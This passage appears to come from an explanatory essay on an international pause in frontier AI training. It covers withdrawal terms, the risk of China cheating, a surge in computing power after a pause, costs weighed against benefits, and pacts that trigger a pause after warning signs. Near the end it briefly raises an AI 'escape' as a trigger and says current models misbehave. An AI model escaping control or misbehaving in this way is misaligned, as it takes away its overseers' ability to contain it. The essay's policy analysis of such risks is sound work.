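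Finke's five-year deadline would put pressure on the new organisation to finish. It would also let any member end the pause by refusing to extend it, whether or not AI had become safer. The limits in MIRI's draft would instead stay until the agency or the members changed them. A government that feared permanent limits might be more willing to sign Finke's version.

Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest large data centre project so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would be free to respond by the time it opened. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. MIRI's 12 months' notice is meant to protect the countries that stay. Before leaving, a country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines, and it could still be attacked afterwards.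 No major power has accepted such terms for leaving an arms treaty, and the United States and China would probably want an easier way out before joining.

A compromise might be to forbid withdrawal for an initial fixed period. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for its first three years. An AI pause could have a shorter ban, then require several months' notice, with inspectors staying at every large data centre during that time. This would give each side some warning without asking it to disarm.

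### China might refuse or cheat

The most common objection is that China would not join a pause, or would join and cheat. If China refused openly, a conditional pause would never start, and the United States would have lost little by proposing it. Lifland wants American developers to pause research first, to show China that the offer is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Pausing first would use up part of the American lead, which is only about six months, a short time to negotiate a treaty. China could also prolong the talks while it caught up.

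Secret cheating is a more serious problem, but a small hidden project would be slow. A country that hid 2% of its chips would need about 50 times as long to do the same computing. It could still gain if its researchers found much more efficient methods, as Moonshot seems to have done with Kimi K2.5. Inspectors would only need to find enough of the hidden chips to make cheating not worth the risk.

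American officials also tend not to mention that China would have the same worry. It would have to trust that the US government was restraining several of the world's richest companies, some of which already work with US intelligence agencies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This is a good reply to people who oppose any slowdown, but it doesn't help much with a pause of several years, which China would also have to want.

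### A pause might store up a surge

If chip factories kept working during a two-year pause on training, developers could have 16 times as much computing power when it ended, at the growth rate Goldstein estimates. They would also have two years of new ideas to try. Finke warns that companies confident of an approaching end date would use the time to prepare. Japan's naval designers did this, and so did the Soviet Union before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961.

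One remedy is to raise the limit in steps, as Finke suggests. If the limit doubled every six months, a sixteenfold increase would take two years, which would give testers time to examine each new generation of models. Members could also slow chip production. MIRI's draft does not require this, although its ban on better chip designs would reduce the surge. A pause might itself reduce demand for chips, because companies could no longer use them to train larger models. But companies would still want chips to serve customers, so the surplus would probably not disappear.

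All these remedies depend on the members still cooperating when the pause ends. If the pause collapsed in a quarrel, as the 1958 halt did, each side would have a strong incentive to use all its chips at once. A pause followed by such a surge could be worse than no pause, unless researchers had used the time to make AI considerably safer.

### Who would gain from a pause?

Critics also suspect that leading companies want a pause because it would keep them in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that competition is driving companies towards dangerous choices, but he does not think the industry should regulate itself. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this by asking for a law and for government power over training and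 releases, but this leaves open whether his company should have so much influence over the law's contents.

Whether a pause would favour the leaders depends on its terms. If it stopped only models stronger than the best existing ones, companies behind the frontier could keep working until they caught up, and China might erase a six-month gap in about six months. MIRI's draft would stop almost everyone at once, so American companies would keep better models than Chinese ones throughout the pause. The United States would also keep its larger stock of chips, which would give it a head start when the pause ended.

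Japan accepted a smaller share of battleships in the 1922 naval treaty, but resentment of that limit contributed to its decision to leave. China might similarly sign an AI pause that preserved an American lead, and the pause could still fail later. Letting China catch up to an agreed level would make the agreement fairer but harder to approve in Washington.

### Certain costs and uncertain benefits

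Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's pause could lead to millions of deaths that AI would have prevented, and its supporters cannot prove that it would save any lives. But an uncertain benefit can still justify a pause if it is large enough. Suppose the delay led to 40 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average as were lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point.

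The estimate's most doubtful assumption is that a pause would reduce the risk at all. In 2023 it was reasonable to ask what researchers would do with the time. Amodei thinks they now have an answer, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study and try to correct. Lifland agrees that extra time is useful, but doubts that one or two years would be enough to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. In his view, a short pause might have all the disadvantages of a pause and only a small part of the benefit, unless the parties used it to agree on a longer one.

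The harm a pause could do is uncertain too. AI might not cure those diseases as quickly as Amodei hopes, and many of its benefits would come from using existing models more widely, which a pause on training would allow. MIRI's draft would let the agency make exceptions for medical AI.

### Pacts with a trigger

Developers could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing now to pause if they saw particular warning signs. Finke cites one such proposal, made by Alaga and Schuett in 2023, called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop the relevant work and tell the others, who would stop similar work too. They would resume the work once they had shown that it was safe. Such a pact would place little burden on developers until something went wrong, and companies might accept it more readily before they know whose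 model will fail first.

The attack on Hugging Face in July could have triggered a pause under a pact. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training that summer after accidents of their own, but for different lengths of time and on terms each set for itself. Under a pact, every member could have stopped the same kind of training on the same day, and an outside group could have judged when it was safe to resume. Both companies had already asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents.

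Companies would have to agree in advance on what counted as a warning sign. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had presented three proposals for slowing AI to employees, and predicted that the company would learn how hard it is to get every developer to agree. A trigger based on test results would also give a company a reason to test less thoroughly, or to argue that a bad result was a mistake. A public event such as a break-in at another company is harder to deny, but by then the damage has begun, and with a more capable system there might not be time for a pause.

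The members could agree on two levels of response. Outside evaluators would come in within days of a worrying test result, and every company would stop the relevant training for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, after a confirmed attack or escape. Any extension would need a vote. American law would probably have to permit such an agreement first, and Chinese developers would need their own government's approval. Before then, the companies could rehearse by warning one another of an invented incident and timing how long each took to stop a small training run.
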